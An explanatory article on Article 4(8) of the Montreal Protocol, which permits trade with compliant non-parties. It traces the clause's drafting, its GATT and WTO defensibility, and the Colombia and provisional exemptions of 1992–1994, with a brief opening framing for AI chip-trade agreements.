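# Article 4(8) of the Montreal Protocol: Trade with Non-Parties That Comply, and What It Suggests for AI Compute Agreements

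## The clause and the trade bans it relaxes

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 treaty under which states limit, and in most cases end, their production and consumption of industrial gases that damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. States that have joined the treaty, called Parties, must also refuse to trade in these gases with states that have not. Article 4(8) makes an exception for an outside state if the Parties' assembly, the Meeting of the Parties, finds that the state keeps the treaty's limits and has submitted data to show it. Few states have used this clause, but it is still relevant to AI because any agreement to restrict trade in AI chips would face the same problem of how to treat a state that follows the rules but will not join.

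### What the Protocol counts

The original treaty covered five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosols, foams and solvents, and three halons, used mainly to put out fires. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), Parties first agreed to halve CFC production and consumption from 1986 levels by 1998 and to freeze halons. They soon tightened the schedule, requiring developed countries to give up halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996, apart from a few essential uses. They also added substances, including the HCFCs that industry had adopted in place of CFCs and, in 2016, the HFCs. Article 5 parties, meaning developing countries whose consumption is below 0.3 kilograms per head, got ten extra years for the early substances. These limits, known as control measures, are in Article 2 and the lettered articles from 2A onwards,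 one for each group of chemicals.

Consumption, in the treaty's sense, is a bookkeeping figure, and nobody has to measure how much gas leaks out of a country's refrigerators. McDonald (1989), in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, a report for the US Department of Energy, gives the reason: users of the gases are scattered and very hard to monitor, so the negotiators regulated national totals instead. The formula is

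consumption = production + imports − exports

with every quantity in ODP tonnes, that is, tonnes multiplied by the ozone-depleting potential of the gas. Suppose a Party makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113, imports 100 tonnes of CFC-12 and exports 300 tonnes of CFC-11. CFC-11 and CFC-12 have a potential of 1.0 and CFC-113 has one of 0.8. Production is therefore 1,400 ODP tonnes, and consumption is 1,400 + 100 − 300 = 1,200. (For HFCs, which do not harm ozone but do warm the climate, Parties count in carbon dioxide equivalents.) The treaty limits production as well as consumption because, on the OECD's account, a limit on only one of them would have given some regions a commercial advantage over others.

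A state outside the treaty has no limit on either figure. As Parties closed plants, producers in that state could expand and take the plants' customers. The market was large. McDonald puts the 1987 output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 at 806,476 tonnes, close to the 1974 peak, for the companies that reported to the American manufacturers' association.

The formula alone would have covered only part of this trade. Gas that a Party bought in bulk from an outsider would have counted towards that Party's consumption, so use among Parties would still have fallen, but the outsider would have had the factories and the profits. Gas inside a finished product would not have counted, because Article 1's definition of a controlled substance excludes anything in a manufactured product. A firm could have filled refrigerators with CFCs in an outside state and sold them in a Party without using that Party's allowance.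 The treaty would not have covered sales between outsiders at all. A tonne of CFC does the same damage wherever it is released, so if production had moved to outside states, the Parties would have lost an industry and done little for the ozone layer.

### The bans

Paragraph 1 of Article 4 requires each Party to ban imports of the controlled substances from any "State not party to this Protocol", and paragraph 2 requires it to ban exports to such a state. The quoted wording is from *Article 4*, as currently published by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff within the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP).

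The 1987 text, in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), at first banned only Article 5 parties from exporting to non-Parties, starting on 1 January 1993. Developed Parties could still export, but under Article 3, from the same date, a Party could no longer subtract exports to non-Parties when calculating its consumption. In the example above, if the 300 tonnes of CFC-11 went to a non-Party in 1993, the exporter's consumption would be 1,500 ODP tonnes instead of 1,200, and it would have to cut domestic use to compensate. The OECD describes the rule as a way to make exporting countries press their customers to join. The rule would have had much less effect on Article 5 parties, whose limits were ten years away, which may be why the negotiators banned their exports outright. In 1990 the Parties extended the ban to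 all Parties and kept the Article 3 rule.

Successive amendments extended both bans to new substances. The table's dates for Annex B, HBFCs and methyl bromide follow from the dates when each amendment entered into force. A State Department letter in the White House's *Amendment to Montreal Protocol ("Beijing Amendment")* (2000) lists those dates.

| Substances | Import ban | Export ban |
|---|---|---|
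| The first five CFCs and three halons (Annex A) | 1 January 1990 | 1 January 1993 |
| Ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform (Annex B) | by 10 August 1993 | 10 August 1993 |
| HBFCs, a minor group of bromine compounds (Annex C, Group II) | by 14 June 1995 | 14 June 1995 |
| Methyl bromide, a pesticide (Annex E) | by 10 November 2000 | 10 November 2000 |
| HCFCs (Annex C, Group I) | 1 January 2004 | 1 January 2004 |
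| Bromochloromethane (Annex C, Group III) | within a year of the Beijing Amendment's entry into force | the same |
| HFCs (Annex F) | 1 January 2033 at the earliest | the same |

Paragraph 3 covers products that contain the gases, such as the refrigerators in the earlier example. The Parties had to draw up a list of these products, and any Party that did not object to the list had a year to ban imports of them from non-Parties. Amendments called for similar lists for Annex B substances and HBFCs. The treaty as it stood in 2018, the consolidated *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), has only one such list, Annex D, which covers only products containing Annex A substances. Article 4 does not ban exports of such products to non-Parties.

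Paragraph 4 extends to products made with the gases but not containing them. Electronics are the obvious example, since manufacturers used CFCs as solvents. The Parties promised only to determine, by 1 January 1994 for Annex A substances, whether banning or restricting such products was feasible. None of the treaty's annexes lists any such product.

Parties also have two weaker duties. They must discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making or using the gases, and they must not give new subsidies, credits or insurance for exports that would help non-parties produce them. Paragraph 7 exempts equipment for recycling or destroying the gases and technology for developing alternatives.

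### Article 4(8), phrase by phrase

The exception begins "Notwithstanding the provisions of this Article" and provides that trade with an outside state "may be permitted" on certain conditions, even where the import, export and product paragraphs forbid it. A decision under the clause (called a determination here) lifts the treaty's ban but leaves each Party to choose whether to trade, because the clause only permits trade and doesn't require it.

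The clause covers only the trade in paragraphs 1 to 4 ter, so the duties on technology and subsidies in paragraphs 5 and 6 still apply. Parties may therefore sell CFCs to a certified outsider, meaning a non-Party with a determination in its favour, but they must still discourage the sale of the technology for making them. The clause's opening words also set aside only Article 4. Read literally, the Article 3 rule still applies, so a Party that exports to a certified outsider cannot subtract those exports from its own consumption, because the buyer remains a non-Party.

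The non-party state must be "determined, by a meeting of the Parties" to meet the conditions. Neither the state itself nor a single Party can make that determination. The Meeting of the Parties is the treaty's supreme decision-making body. It reviews how the treaty is working, adjusts the limits and adopts amendments, and it normally meets once a year. Article 4(8) sets no deadline or special voting rule for a determination.

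Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, describes how the Meeting asked the Implementation Committee to review data from states that wanted an exemption. The Committee makes recommendations to the Meeting, which decides. It began in 1990 with five members and has had ten since 1992. The members are Parties, not individual experts, and the Meeting elects them for two-year terms, taking geographical balance into account. By August 1993 the Committee had considered data from 22 states and accepted 13 as sufficient.

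Two features of the Committee affected how thorough this review could be. First, its rules gave outside states no right to attend, and Victor found only one occasion when non-Parties came. The Committee had invited Armenia, Georgia and Kyrgyzstan because their trade with Russia tied them to Russia's compliance problems. Second, up to 1995, the end of the period Victor studied, the Committee had never verified any state's data, though it had the authority to do so. The Secretariat checked whether incoming figures were reasonable, and the Committee spent its time on missing figures. A determination in those years therefore relied on what a state reported about itself.

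The state must show "full compliance" with Article 2, the lettered articles, "and this Article". Complying with Article 2 and the lettered articles means keeping to the limits on production and consumption as if it had joined the treaty. The wording does not make clear whether a developing country outside the treaty can rely on the ten-year delay, because Article 5 grants the delay to "any Party" and Article 4(8) does not mention Article 5.

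"This Article" refers to Article 4, which contains the trade bans. A certified non-Party must therefore ban imports of the gases from other non-Parties and exports to them, and must also ban imports of the listed products from them. Without this condition, it could buy the gases from Parties and resell them to states with no limits, or buy from those states and resell to Parties. Each exemption therefore tightens the ban on the remaining non-Parties, because one more country must refuse to trade the gases with them.

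The conditions in Article 4(8) also omit Article 4B, which was added to the treaty in 1997 and requires Parties to license all imports and exports of the gases. A non-Party therefore has to achieve the results but does not have to set up the licensing system that helps Parties achieve them.

Lastly, the state must have submitted data "to that effect as specified in Article 7". This is demanding for a government that has never run an ozone programme. Article 7 requires separate figures for the production, imports and exports of each substance, first for a baseline year and then annually, within nine months of the end of the year. The baseline is 1986 for the original CFCs and halons, 1989 for Annex B substances, HCFCs and HBFCs, and 1991 for methyl bromide. A state without records may give its best possible estimates for the baseline, but the article makes no such allowance for annual figures.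 The state must also report separately how much of each substance it used as raw material for other chemicals and how much it destroyed. It must divide its imports and exports between Parties and non-Parties, so that the Committee can check whether it has kept to the trade bans as well as the limits.

### How the wording changed

The 1987 exemption let Parties import from a non-party certified as compliant, but it did not cover exports. This made little difference to developed Parties, since nothing in the 1987 text stopped them from exporting. An Article 5 Party, however, could not have exported to even a compliant non-party after 1992. The London Amendment of 1990, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), extended the export ban to all Parties and the exemption to exports.

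| Version | Trade that Parties may permit | Articles the outsider must comply with |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | imports | 2 and 4 |
| London, 1990 | imports and exports | 2, 2A to 2E, and 4 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | imports and exports in paragraphs 1 to 4 ter | adds 2G (HBFCs) |
| Montreal, 1997 | the same | adds 2H (methyl bromide) |
| Beijing, 1999 | the same | adds 2F (HCFCs) and 2I (bromochloromethane) |
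| Kigali, 2016 | the same | adds 2J (HFCs) |

The Copenhagen Amendment, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex III* (1992), replaced the clause's list of paragraph numbers with a range. Later drafters numbered new bans to fall within that range (1 qua, 2 quin and so on), so they did not have to change that part of the clause again. Copenhagen also introduced the first limits on HCFCs and methyl bromide but left both out of the compliance test. It imposed no trade ban on either, and a new paragraph 10 required the Parties to consider by 1996 whether to add one. The Parties added a ban for methyl bromide in the *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997) and for HCFCs in the Beijing Amendment, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* (1999), each time widening the compliance test to cover that substance.

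The Secretariat's consolidated text already has the Kigali wording, "Articles 2A to 2J", but under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, all the Kigali changes to Article 4 take effect on 1 January 2033, or later if fewer than seventy parties have ratified by then. Until they take effect, the test stops at Article 2I and does not cover HFCs.

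As written, the test is cumulative, so a state that wanted to buy only HCFCs would also have to comply with the limits on CFCs, halons and methyl bromide. Victor describes the test more narrowly, as compliance with the measures for the substance in question. That may accurately describe how the Committee worked, but the clause contains no such limit.

### When a Party counts as an outsider

The London Amendment also added Article 4(9), which changed the meaning of "State not party to this Protocol". In 1987 the term covered only states that had not joined the treaty. Since London it has also included, "with respect to a particular controlled substance", any state that has not agreed to the control measures in effect for that substance. A country can therefore be a Party for CFCs but a non-party for carbon tetrachloride.

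The Parties change the treaty in two ways. They can speed up the schedule for a substance already on the list by adopting an adjustment, which binds every Party about six months later. Adding a substance or a new article requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it, and ratification takes years in many countries. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), 65 Parties had ratified the London Amendment by 31 July 1993. The Handbook prints London's changes in bold, Copenhagen's in italics and the superseded passages in brackets, because different states were bound by different versions of the treaty.

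Every amendment that brought a new substance under control thus turned some existing Parties into non-parties for that substance, without any action on their part. The United States, for example, had helped create the treaty and had ratified it in 1988. But when President Clinton sent the Beijing Amendment to the Senate in June 2000, the Senate had not yet approved the 1997 amendment, and a state cannot ratify an amendment before the earlier ones. Once the Beijing controls were in effect, Article 4(9) would make the United States a non-party for bromochloromethane until it ratified. HCFCs were a harder case, because their control measures are split between the Copenhagen and Beijing Amendments, and the Parties later disagreed over which of the two a state had to accept.

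Article 4(9) also let more states use Article 4(8). The 1987 clause could help only states that had never joined the Protocol. From the London Amendment onwards, a Party that had not yet ratified an amendment could apply for the same exemption, and most later uses of the clause were of this kind. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists nine decisions. The first two, both from 1992, concern Colombia and non-Parties to the Protocol itself. The titles of the other seven refer to the London or Beijing Amendment or to HCFCs.

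### What a determination does not bring

A non-party certified as compliant gets access to trade and little else. Like any outside state, it may send observers to the Meeting of the Parties, but it has no vote there. This matters because the Parties can tighten the limits it must meet. A government might have planned around the 1987 schedule, which cut CFCs to half their 1986 level by 1998. By the end of 1992, it would have found that "full compliance" would mean no CFCs at all from 1996, because of decisions it had no say in. A Party that is late in ratifying an amendment is in a better position because it keeps its vote.

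A determination under Article 4(8) also does not make a non-party eligible for funding. The financial mechanism that the Parties set up in 1990 under Article 10 pays for projects in Article 5 parties, and this excludes developing countries outside the treaty, however well they comply.

A determination also has no guaranteed duration. The clause sets no term and no procedure for renewal or withdrawal. But the state must currently be in full compliance, and its evidence is data for particular years, which goes out of date. Nothing in the text prevents a Meeting from putting an end date on a determination, or from asking for new data and deciding differently.

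## Why the 1987 negotiators exempted compliant outsiders

The exemption seems to have been an American idea. It appears in UNEP's *Revised Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons Submitted by the US* (1986), dated ten months before governments adopted the treaty. The draft would have required each Party to ban bulk imports of CFCs from any non-party "unless such state is in full compliance" with the control measures and the trade article and has submitted data to show it. The condition was in square brackets, which mark treaty wording that is still open. A second bracketed passage made the same exception to a ban on investing in CFC factories in non-parties.

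The draft does not explain the exemption. The only reason in the working papers appears three months later, when a sub-group on trade asked whether bans on trade with non-parties would breach the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). The sub-group's argument came too late to have produced the clause, although the American drafters may have had the same point in mind.

In Geneva in December 1986, experts from 25 countries discussed the American draft and texts from Canada, three Nordic countries and the European Community. According to UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986), they argued mainly about which gases to limit and whether to limit production or emissions. The report contains no discussion of the exemption.

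When the experts met again in Vienna in February 1987, trade with outsiders had become a main issue. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) records the concern of the chairman, Winfried Lang of Austria, that states that stayed out might seek advantages over the Parties. The European Community now wanted a total ban on imports from non-parties. Most experts agreed on the need to restrict such imports and to discourage capital and factories from moving to non-parties. Lang proposed a sub-group to work on the trade questions.

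### The GATT problem

GATT is a 1947 treaty that limits the barriers its members may put up against one another's goods. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has administered it since 1995. The OECD identifies three of its rules that a ban on trade with non-parties could breach:

- Article I requires a member to give the products of every other member the best treatment it gives to like products from anywhere.
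- Article XI forbids import and export bans altogether, with a few exceptions. Members may use duties and taxes instead.
- Article XIII requires a member that does restrict a product to restrict it equally for all members.

Suppose three GATT members make CFC-12 and only two have joined the Protocol. If one party buys CFC-12 from the other but refuses the same gas from the non-party, the non-party can complain under all three articles.

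The importing country would then have to rely on the general exceptions in Article XX. Paragraph (b) covers measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". Paragraph (g) covers measures relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources, if the country also restricts its own production or consumption. In either case, the article's opening words also forbid the country from applying the measure as a disguised restriction on trade, or in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably "between countries where the same conditions prevail".

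The sub-group provisionally concluded that paragraph (b), and "possibly also" paragraph (g), would permit the bans if the Parties could show that the bans were not arbitrary or unjustifiable. Its report does not explain the doubt about (g), but in 1987 it was not settled whether the ozone layer was an exhaustible natural resource in GATT's sense. Several experts thought discrimination "would not arise at all" if the bans exempted non-parties that could demonstrate full compliance with the control measures. The sub-group also noted two precedents, the wildlife-trade convention CITES and a resolution under the London Dumping Convention on exporting waste for disposal at sea.

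### The experts' argument

The report gives the experts' view in one sentence. Spelled out, the reasoning is probably this:

1. Article XX allows a ban that protects health or conserves a natural resource, so long as the ban does not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail.
2. For a ban meant to protect the ozone layer, the conditions that matter are whether a country limits its production and consumption of the gases, refuses to trade in them with countries that do not, and reports its figures.
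3. Parties do these things.
4. If the ban spares every outsider that also does them, it applies only to countries that do not.
5. The ban therefore separates countries by their conduct and not by their membership, and the conditions in the two groups are not the same.

The argument works as a defence under Article XX, but "would not arise at all" is too strong. Article I compares products, and CFC-12 is the same gas whether it comes from a country with strict limits or none. Article XI forbids even a ban that treats every country alike. A Party would therefore still need Article XX, and the exemption would make its defence there easier.

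The exemption also makes the trade ban easier to defend as "necessary" under paragraph (b). The OECD notes that earlier GATT and WTO panels did not accept a measure as necessary if the country could reasonably have used one less inconsistent with GATT. A ban that included compliant outsiders would be open to that objection, because exempting them would protect the ozone layer equally well.

The third premise is the weakest, because not all Parties comply. The OECD reports that the Russian Federation breached the limits in 1996, and that Latvia and Lithuania did so at around the same time. The Meeting of the Parties responded mainly by supporting international aid for their phase-outs, and Article 4 did not require other Parties to stop buying from them. An outsider with the same record would have faced a full ban, and the exemption does not remove that difference. The Parties could reply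 that a Party in breach has accepted the limits and is accountable to the Implementation Committee, so conditions there differ from those in a country that has promised nothing. That is reasonable, but it relies partly on membership.

### From a half-sentence to Article 4(8)

In February the sub-group drafted a trade article that repeated the bracketed exemption five times, for bulk imports, products containing the gases, products made with them, exports of technology, and subsidies. A compliant outsider would have had nearly everything a Party had.

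The negotiators then narrowed the exemption. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), on the April session in Geneva, contains a draft that gives the exemption its own paragraph. It covers only imports, which "may be permitted" for a number of years still to be filled in. The Americans had told the same session that they wanted as many states as possible to take part, and to make it unprofitable for countries not to accept "their share of responsibility". A permanent exemption is compatible with the second aim, since a state that keeps to the limits has accepted its share. But it could reduce participation, because a state that can keep its trade without joining has less reason to join. This may be why the negotiators added the time limit, though the report does not explain it.

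The legal drafters who met in The Hague in July left more choices open. In UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol on [Chlorofluorocarbons] [and Other Ozone-Depleting Substances]* (1987), the exemption covers either any non-party or only states that have signed the Protocol but not yet ratified it. It lasts two or three years from the treaty's entry into force. The Parties can extend it only if they determine at a meeting that the state meets all the conditions and that an extension is "fully consistent" with protecting the ozone layer.

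The periods in this draft do not fit together. Parties had a year to ban bulk imports, so the exemption would have allowed one or two more years of that trade. But they had four years to ban products containing the gases, so the exemption from that ban would have expired before the ban was due. The only limit in force during the exemption would have been a freeze on production and imports at 1986 levels, because the first cut was four years away. The drafters explained some of this in a footnote, saying that somebody needed to define the paragraph's objectives before they could draft it satisfactorily.

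The clause had two plausible purposes. One was to help governments that intended to join but had slow parliaments, which would have required covering only signatories, for two or three years. The other was to offer a permanent alternative to joining, open to any non-party. The adopted text is much closer to a permanent alternative. The Montreal conference dropped the time limit, the option of covering only signatories and the separate test of consistency with the treaty's aims. The July draft had required a determination by a meeting only for extensions, but the conference required one from the start.

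| Text | Trade exempted | Who qualifies | Who decides | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US draft, November 1986 | bulk imports; investment in factories | compliant non-parties | not stated | no limit |
| Trade sub-group, February 1987 | all imports; technology exports; subsidies | compliant non-parties | not stated | no limit |
| Trade sub-group, April 1987 | imports | compliant non-parties | not stated | limited, period left blank |
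| Legal drafters, July 1987 | imports | compliant non-parties, or only compliant signatories | the Parties, for extensions | two or three years, then extensions |
| Protocol, September 1987 | imports | compliant non-parties | the Parties, in every case | no limit |

These changes matter for the GATT argument. The early drafts automatically exempted an outsider that complied and reported. The adopted text keeps it under the ban until the Meeting of the Parties acts, even if it is behaving exactly as the Parties do.

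### Testing the argument against US–Shrimp

The sub-group knew that its view was not binding. A legal expert from GATT told the April session that the trade article would be permissible under Article XX(b), but that only GATT's members could decide this, normally after one member had complained about another. He added that a challenge would become more likely as the Parties controlled more commodities, though this was a practical judgement, not a legal one.

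The closest later test was a dispute over a US law that banned imports of shrimp from countries that the State Department had not certified as protecting sea turtles from shrimp nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. In *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body held that the law was the kind of measure Article XX(g) covers, but that the United States had applied it in an arbitrary and unjustifiable way. The United States revised its guidelines, and Malaysia complained again. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised scheme.

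Much of the ruling helps the Protocol. The Appellate Body accepted that turtles are an exhaustible natural resource and read the phrase in light of present-day environmental concerns, which makes Article XX(g) a safer defence than it looked in 1987. It also said that a measure does not fall outside Article XX merely because it makes market access depend on the exporting country's policies. But its objections to the American scheme bear on three features of Article 4(8).

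Only the Parties judge compliance. The Appellate Body objected to how the State Department certified other countries, though not to an importing country doing so. Applicants had no formal hearing, received no written reasons if they failed, and could not appeal. Article 4(8) provides for none of these either, and outside states had no right to attend the Implementation Committee. The Parties would have a better case than the United States had, because an assembly of many governments that checks reported figures against published limits has less room for favouritism than one importing country. But some of those governments have chemical companies that compete with the applicant's. The argument therefore holds only if the Parties hear the applicant and explain a refusal, which the treaty leaves to their practice.

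The word "may" causes more trouble because it lets a Party refuse CFCs from an outsider that the Meeting has found fully compliant. If that Party still buys CFCs from other Parties, its refusal can rest only on membership or on some unrelated motive, such as protecting a domestic producer. The Party could not say that the Protocol obliged it to refuse, because the determination has lifted the ban. A WTO panel looks at how a country applies a measure as well as how it is written, so the experts' argument protects only Parties that actually open their markets to certified outsiders.

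In 1998 the Appellate Body faulted the United States for requiring other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, whatever their conditions. US officials had even refused shrimp caught with the approved turtle-safe nets if the country it came from had no certificate. The United States then revised its guidelines to require a programme "comparable in effectiveness" instead, and in 2001 the Appellate Body found that flexible enough.

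Article 4(8) is closer in substance to the rule that passed than to the one that failed in 1998, although its demand for full compliance with the treaty's own limits makes it sound like the latter. As the OECD points out, the Protocol sets the results and lets each country choose taxes, quotas, product bans or voluntary agreements to achieve them. Judging a whole country by its national total also makes more sense here, because CFCs harm ozone however they are made, whereas a turtle-safe net makes a particular catch harmless to turtles.

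The clause is still stricter in some cases than a test of comparable effectiveness, because its limits apply separately to each group of gases. An outsider that cut CFCs far faster than required but slightly exceeded the halon limit could do more for the ozone layer than many Parties and still not qualify for the exemption.

Developing countries outside the treaty have the strongest complaint. The clause leaves unclear whether they can use the ten-year delay. If they cannot, two countries with the same income and consumption per head would face different limits only because one had joined. The Appellate Body criticised something similar in 1998, when the United States had given countries in the Caribbean and western Atlantic three years to adapt and others only four months. The Parties could avoid this problem by interpreting the clause to include the delay.

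The Appellate Body also criticised the United States for negotiating seriously with some countries but not with the four that complained. The Protocol's negotiators had invited every country, but attendance was uneven. Experts from 33 countries came to the April session, where Ghana's representative pointed out how few were from developing countries. China and India sent nobody to any of the three sessions. Colombia approved the April report only with reservations, because the working papers had not been available in Spanish. The uneven attendance probably would not make the Protocol's trade measures fail the Appellate Body's test, since the 2001 ruling required serious, good-faith efforts to negotiate, not a concluded agreement, and any state could join the Protocol later.

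### Why nobody brought a case

The OECD found that, up to 1997, no country had brought a formal dispute over trade measures under any multilateral environmental agreement, including the Protocol. *Understanding the WTO* also reports no such challenge in the GATT or WTO. There are therefore only opinions on whether the bans are legal. The GATT expert thought they were, and the 1987 sub-group provisionally agreed. The OECD declined to predict a result but listed points that a panel might weigh in the bans' favour: the scientific assessments behind the treaty, the international consensus, and the exemption itself, which meant that any discrimination was not based on treaty membership as such.

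The lack of cases is weak evidence of how a panel would have ruled, because few states were left to complain. By 1997 the Protocol had 163 Parties. The 24 states outside it had a combined population of about 120 million, and none was a significant producer or consumer. Many more states were outsiders for particular gases, since only 72 had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment. The OECD thought their membership of the Protocol would restrain them from suing over one of its amendments.

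The Parties also never banned products made with CFCs but not containing them, which would have been the hardest measure to defend. Their technical panel advised against such a ban in 1993 because CFC solvents left no detectable trace in electronics, and the cost of testing so many products would have greatly outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer. By accepting this advice, the Parties avoided a dispute over whether GATT allows a country to treat two physically identical products differently because of how they were made.

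The ozone treaties' procedures for settling disputes are open only to their members, so a full non-party would have had to sue at the WTO, which it could do only if it was a WTO member. For a state that already kept to the limits, it was simpler to ask the Meeting of the Parties for a determination.

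## Colombia and the provisional scheme of 1992 to 1994

In November 1992, the Fourth Meeting of the Parties in Copenhagen made Colombia the first state to receive a determination under Article 4(8). It also offered every other non-party a temporary exemption if it submitted data by the end of March 1993. Twenty-two governments submitted data. Two years later, only Poland and Turkey still had an exemption, and both were Parties to the original treaty.

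### Why 1 January 1993 mattered

The import ban hurt only non-parties that exported the controlled gases, and few of the remaining non-parties produced them. The export ban on the first CFCs and halons to be controlled was a bigger threat to those countries. It took effect on 1 January 1993, five weeks after the Copenhagen meeting closed. A non-party with no CFC factory would then have had to service its refrigerators from stock or buy from another non-party.

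UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* (1992) lists 25 states, including Colombia, that attended without having joined the Protocol. One delegate, evidently Russia's, complained that most other former Soviet states had not joined either. CFC sales to those states had recently been domestic and were about to become trade with non-Parties.

The London Amendment had made it harder to tell which states counted as non-parties. It had entered into force on 10 August 1992, but many Parties to the 1987 treaty had not yet ratified it. In UNEP's *Decision IV/17A*, the Parties agreed that these states could keep buying the CFCs and halons covered by the 1987 treaty, because the export ban on those substances applied only to states outside that treaty. They would lose access only to the Annex B substances (ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform), starting on 10 August 1993.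 A state that had joined neither agreement would lose access to the first group in January 1993 and the second in August.

### Colombia's exemption

In UNEP's *Decision IV/17B*, the Parties applied Article 4(8) to Colombia from 1 January 1993 until the Protocol and the London Amendment entered into force for the country. The exemption started on the same day as the export ban, so supply to Colombian importers was not interrupted. It also covered Colombia's sales to Parties.

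Colombia had sent data to the Secretariat and then to the Meeting, as Article 7 specifies. The Parties accepted the data as evidence that it was complying with both the limits and the trade bans. The decision does not include any figures or the years the data covered. There is also no sign that the Implementation Committee had reviewed the data. Its president, Carola Bjorklund, described the Committee's work to the same Meeting, but the record of her speech does not mention Colombia.

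"Full compliance" was easier to achieve in 1992 than it sounds. The Parties had agreed to phase out CFCs and halons, but the limit for both was still the 1986 level, and the first limits on Annex B substances began only in 1993. Colombia therefore had to show that it was using no more CFCs and halons than in 1986 and refusing to trade in them with other non-Parties.

Even this was more than Colombia would have had to do as a member, because it would have been an Article 5 party, free to increase its use of CFCs until 1999. The Parties tested it against Articles 2 and 2A to 2E and did not mention Article 5's ten-year delay, which suggests that developing countries outside the treaty had to meet the ordinary schedule. This is weak evidence, because Colombia said it met that schedule and the Parties therefore did not have to decide whether the delay applied to it.

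The Parties did not ask Colombia for any further data. Read literally, the decision would have let Colombia trade indefinitely without joining, whatever happened to its consumption. The Parties clearly expected it to join, since they tied the end of the exemption to its membership. Colombia was still a non-Party when the Fifth Meeting opened in Bangkok on 17 November 1993, according to UNEP's *Report of the 5th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1993). An unnamed non-Party, possibly Colombia, told the Meeting that it had finished its domestic procedures for joining and had only to deposit the papers. Colombia acceded the next month, and the Protocol took effect for it in March 1994, ending an exemption that had lasted about fourteen months.

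### A provisional exemption for everyone else

An outsider that missed the Copenhagen meeting, or had no figures ready for it, would have had to wait until late 1993 for a determination, with the export ban in force in the meantime. UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* dealt with this by exempting states first and examining them later:

1. By 31 March 1993, the state notified the Secretariat that it was in full compliance and sent Article 7 data to support this.
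2. Parties could then export to it until the Fifth Meeting.
3. The Secretariat passed the data to the Implementation Committee and to all the Parties.
4. The Fifth Meeting took a final decision, considering any comments from the Committee.

This stretched the clause, which calls for a finding about a particular state. At Copenhagen the Parties instead made a determination about any state that might later claim to comply, before seeing any figures. They called it provisional, probably to reconcile it with the text. The Parties used the same method for HCFCs in 2003.

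The exemption was also narrower than Colombia's. It lifted only the export bans, in paragraphs 2 and 2 bis, so an outsider could buy the gases from Parties but could not sell Parties the gases or products containing them. The decision gives no reason for this restriction, but a plausible one is that letting outsiders sell to Parties before anyone had checked their figures would have revived the original worry about factories moving outside the treaty. Buying from a Party does no extra harm if the outsider keeps its consumption below the limit.

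Non-parties applying for the exemption had to send their 1992 figures by the end of March 1993, six months before the deadline for parties. The exemption began only when they filed, or perhaps at the March deadline, since the wording is unclear. Either way, a full non-party other than Colombia was not exempt at the start of January.

Even British officials found the rules hard to follow. A summary by the government's Global Atmosphere Division (1993) gave 12 May 1993 as the last date for a Party to ratify the London Amendment, or submit data, and avoid the August ban. (A ratification takes effect after ninety days.) Nolan and Godfrey, two officials in the same division, admitted in a letter that the issue had "a tendency of being confusing" and advised that only countries outside the 1987 Protocol needed to send data by 31 March. This was risky because the scheme had only one deadline, so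 a late ratifier that followed the advice and then missed the August date would have had no exemption.

### What the Committee accepted

The Committee considered the applications in Geneva on 26 August 1993. Victor's totals, 22 applicants and 13 acceptances, come from this meeting. UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (1993) lists them all.

| Applicants | Data accepted | More information needed |
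|---|---|---|
| Full non-parties | Guyana, Lithuania, Myanmar, Viet Nam | Comoros, Congo, Dominican Republic, Gabon, Laos, Madagascar, Mali, Suriname |
| Late ratifiers of the London Amendment | Belgium, Hong Kong (then a British territory), Jordan, Nicaragua, Poland, Sudan, Turkey, Uruguay, Yugoslavia | Malta |

Nine of the ten late ratifiers passed, but only four of the twelve full non-parties did. The late ratifiers had an advantage because most of them already had to report under the 1987 treaty. For most full non-parties, this was probably the first return they had ever made. UNEP had invited non-Parties to its regional workshops on data reporting, but countries still needed an office to count imports.

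The only fault the Committee recorded was missing information. It did not report that any applicant had exceeded a limit, and it did not publish the figures or explain how it had judged them. Seven of its ten members attended the meeting, a single sitting that ended at a quarter past four. They also discussed the European Community's data, the aid agencies' work, the Parties' own reports and a new reporting form. They probably could not have done much more than check that the forms were complete.

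A UNEP official told the same meeting that the most reliable figures came from countries that required a special licence to import the gases. Many others relied on figures volunteered by industry associations, and customs codes worked badly for mixtures. The scheme did not require applicants to explain how they had obtained their figures, so an incomplete return could count against a country more than an inaccurate one.

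The Committee accepted Lithuania's data in 1993, when CFC and halon use had only to stay at or below the 1986 level. By late 1995, as Victor describes, the country's prime minister was asking for five more years to carry out some of the controls. The 1993 figures may have been correct, but compliance with a freeze is little evidence that a country can manage a phase-out, especially if its economy has shrunk since the baseline year.

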